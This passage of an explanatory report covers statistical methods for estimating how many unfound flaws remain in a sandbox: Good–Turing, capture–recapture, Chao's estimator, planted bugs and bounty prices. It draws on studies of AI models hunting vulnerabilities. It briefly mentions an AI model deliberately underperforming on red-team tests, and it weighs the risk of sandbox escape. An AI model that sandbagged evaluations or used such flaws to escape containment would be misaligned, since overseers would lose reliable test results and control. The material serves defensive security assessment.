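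The estimate can also be too low because modern fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for purely random testing substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, so a tester who trusted those estimators might stop far too early. The paper proposed estimators that allow for this effect, known as adaptive bias. The same bias probably affects estimates for AI models, since many models seemed to learn during the Windows kernel searches.

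The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth input takes a long branch that no earlier input took. This raises the number of pieces of code reached by exactly one input from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that number by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme's method instead counts the inputs that reached code no other input reached. There are three, so the estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing error, and a tester who waited for the risk to fall below a set level wasted a seventh as much time.

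When AI models scan the same code repeatedly, many of their reports appear only once. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) report that the security company Snyk had five configurations of Claude each scan ten small programs five times. The models made 161 distinct reports that were not on a reference list from Snyk's own scanner, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. By the Good–Turing method, a sixth run of all the scans would add about 80/5, or 16, new reports, though some would be false alarms.

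Repeatable results can be more misleading than erratic ones. On the largest program, Claude Opus 4.6 got the same score in all five runs and missed every path-traversal flaw on the reference list. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. An owner who had only those five runs would have seen little sign that any flaws remained.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If they mark 100 fish, and 10 of the 50 in the second catch have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish have marks and the lake holds about 500. This is capture–recapture. For two searches that find n₁ and n₂ bugs, with m in common, the estimated total is

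n₁ × n₂ / m

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides data for trying this on AI models. In the study, 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software searched for security flaws in a program that passes requests on to AI models. The program's flaws were not public at the time. Each combination searched twice and then reviewed its own reports. Another model checked the reports that remained, and a flaw counted only if a working demonstration confirmed it. The study confirmed 265 distinct flaws. The last column of the next table applies the formula to four of the models.

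| Model | Flaws in first run | Flaws in second run | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

All four estimates are far below 265. Gemma's second run repeated everything from the first and added four flaws, so the formula implies that Gemma had found every flaw, but other models found 242 more. The formula assumes that a flaw found in the first run is no more likely than any other to be found in the second, but each model found the flaws that were easy for it and missed the same hard ones in both runs.

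Comparing different models works better, because their weaknesses differ. Of the 265 flaws, 38 (14.3 per cent) were each found by only one of the 24 combinations. Anne Chao's estimator, which ecologists use to count species, infers the number of unseen flaws from f₁, the number found by exactly one searcher, and f₂, the number found by exactly two. If the number of searchers who find a flaw follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, then for every flaw that nobody finds, λ flaws have one finder and λ²/2 have two. The estimated number of unseen flaws is therefore f₁²/(2f₂). With 24 searchers, a small correction multiplies this by 23/24.

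Galea Curmi and Wilde did not publish f₂, the number of flaws with exactly two finders, so their study gives only a range. If f₂ was 38, about 18 flaws are unseen and the total is 283. If it was only 20, about 35 are unseen and the total is 300. The jackknife, a related method, needs only f₁, the number of flaws with exactly one finder. It gives 38 × 23/24, or about 36 unseen flaws, and a total of 301.

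These totals are probably too low as well. Chao's formula gives a minimum when some flaws are harder to find than others, and it can't account for a flaw that every searcher misses for the same reason. All 24 combinations started from the same list of about 150 files, chosen by automatic pattern matching, so they were all likely to miss a flaw in any other file. They also had the same instructions, which told them to read the code without running it. Other parts of the study, which included searches with different instructions, led to 65 confirmed findings, a mix of security flaws and ordinary bugs, that none of the 48 main runs had produced.

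Even a few dozen unseen flaws could leave a substantial risk of escape. Suppose a sandbox's developers have fixed every known flaw, but between 18 and 35 unknown ones remain, and one in fifty of those would allow an escape. The mean number of usable bugs is then between 0.36 and 0.7, and the ceiling on the chance of escape is between 30 and 50 per cent.

### A stronger attacker can make a clean result worthless

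*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how a security assessor could use Good–Turing estimation, but its assurance covers only attackers who have no more resources than the assessor and no better fuzzer. Every estimate in this section should be limited to the same kind of attacker.

An upper limit based on a red team's failure to find a bug can be far too low for a stronger attacker. In the earlier logistic model of capability, a hard bug had a discovery rate of 0.009 per cent an hour for the weaker attacker and 5 per cent an hour for the stronger one. If the weaker attacker works as the owner's red team for 1,000 hours, it has a 91 per cent chance of finding nothing. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent an hour, which is correct for the red team. But the stronger attacker's rate is 17 times that limit, and it has a 99 per cent chance of finding the bug within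 100 hours.

Suppose an owner starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that the bug exists. The next table shows how much different clean tests should lower that estimate.

| Tester that finds nothing | Chance of finding nothing if the bug exists | Owner's belief afterwards that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, 1,000 hours | 91% | 48% |
| Weaker, 10,000 hours | 40% | 29% |
| Stronger, 100 hours | 0.7% | 0.7% |
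| Unable to find this kind of bug, any number of hours | 100% | 50% |

The last row assumes the threshold model, in which there are some bugs a weaker attacker cannot find. The owner can't tell from the test results whether this row or the first one applies, because both testers return the same empty report.

A search can find no bugs in code that has them. In *Needles and haystacks*, a small test by the security company Semgrep, several models received an OpenBSD file containing the old flaw that Mythos had found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed it in all eight attempts. Models did much better when they received single functions instead of the whole file. An account published by APNIC (2026) describes how a specialised workflow let commercial models replicate such finds, so tools matter here, as they did in the Windows kernel searches.

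A scan by the strongest available model isn't enough on its own to estimate the remaining risk. Aikido, another security company, describes a scan of the file-transfer program curl in which Mythos reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Curl's developers judged only one to be real. Within days, the project received reports of 17 vulnerabilities from people using other AI tools. If a sandbox's owner had relied on the Mythos scan alone, their estimate would have been badly wrong, even though Mythos was among the most capable models at finding vulnerabilities.

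### How to make a clean test more informative

The table suggests that a stronger tester helps most, but the tester's prompt and materials also matter. When Galea Curmi and Wilde replaced a minimal prompt with a detailed one, GLM-5.1 went from 30.5 confirmed flaws per run to 71.5, while GPT-5.5 went only from 80 to 86.5. A red team that used GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt would have missed more than half of the flaws the model could find. But adding a map of how the program's functions call one another reduced GLM-5.1's count to 42, although the researchers had expected it to help.

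Using several different models makes shared blind spots less likely. SRLabs compared four models on two programs, and only two of the 53 categories of vulnerability they reported were reported by all four, though SRLabs counted reported categories, not confirmed flaws. Using more models needn't cost much. GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws per run than GPT-5.5, at 11 cents each instead of $1.25.

Giving the same searcher more computing power helps it find bugs that it finds slowly, but not bugs that it can't find at all. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a test of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 known vulnerabilities. The larger run used 50 processor cores for 24 hours on each target, about 33 times the computing of the standard run, and found no more bugs. An owner who sees results level off like this should change the search method before concluding that no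 bugs are left.

Access to source code gives the red team an advantage over an attacker without it. If the team finds no escape, the result also applies to an attacker who is somewhat more skilled but lacks the code. This advantage mostly disappears for open-source sandboxes, but the owner can still give the team the exact configuration, passwords and network rules, which an attacker would have to discover. OpenAI gave some of its agents such inside knowledge when it attacked its own defences.

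Testing each layer separately also helps. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and a tester has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each one in any attempt. If an escape requires breaking all three in the same attempt, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and 90 attempts starting inside the sandbox have only a 9 per cent chance of producing an escape. If the owner instead lets the tester start directly in front of each layer, 30 attempts at each have a 96 per cent chance of breaking that layer. Those 90 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of revealing a flaw in every layer.

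### Planting bugs to test the testers

An owner can estimate how much a red team misses by hiding bugs in a copy of the system. If the team finds nine of ten planted bugs and no real ones, it would probably have found a real bug of the same kind. An owner who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that such a bug existed should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If the team finds only two of the ten planted bugs and no real ones, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

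If a team finds all 30 planted bugs, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most about 10 per cent of such bugs. Planted bugs can also expose a tester that gives up early or an AI model that deliberately underperforms, as long as neither can tell which bugs were planted.

A search for planted bugs can also find real ones. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source software containing planted bugs. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that the systems found most of them, along with 18 real vulnerabilities.

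The method is limited because people can plant only the kinds of bug they know about. Nobody in 2010 could have tested a red team with a planted Spectre leak. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than bugs that have survived years of review, which would make the red team look better than it is. Team Atlanta's benchmark reduces this problem by combining 15 hand-made bugs with real ones. An owner could go further by using unpublished bugs that another searcher recently found in the same sandbox. These bugs survived earlier checks, and descriptions of them can't be in the tested model's training data.

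### What exploit prices reveal

Companies pay bounties for reported vulnerabilities, and brokers buy exploits to sell to governments and others. Each genuine sale of a sandbox escape proves that the version it targets could be escaped. A high price suggests that escapes are hard to find, but buyers may also be paying for secrecy or because they badly want access to a particular target.

An unclaimed bounty gives a rough limit on how easily experts can find escapes. Suppose a company offers $250,000 for an escape, and skilled researchers cost $100 an hour. They would break even by finding one every 2,500 hours, which is about a 0.04 per cent chance per hour of work. If many researchers know about the offer and nobody claims it for a year, they probably expect an escape to take more than 2,500 hours to find.

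This reasoning is weaker than the rule of three because nobody knows how many people tried. Some may have found an escape and kept it or sold it elsewhere for more. But a bounty attracts people with different methods, so they are less likely than members of a single team to all miss the same bug.

A bounty's price also goes out of date when search becomes cheaper. If an AI model finds escapes at the researchers' break-even rate but costs $5 an hour, it spends about $12,500 on average to find an escape that would have cost the researchers $250,000. The sandbox is no weaker than before, but the unclaimed bounty is now weak evidence of how much an attacker would have to spend.
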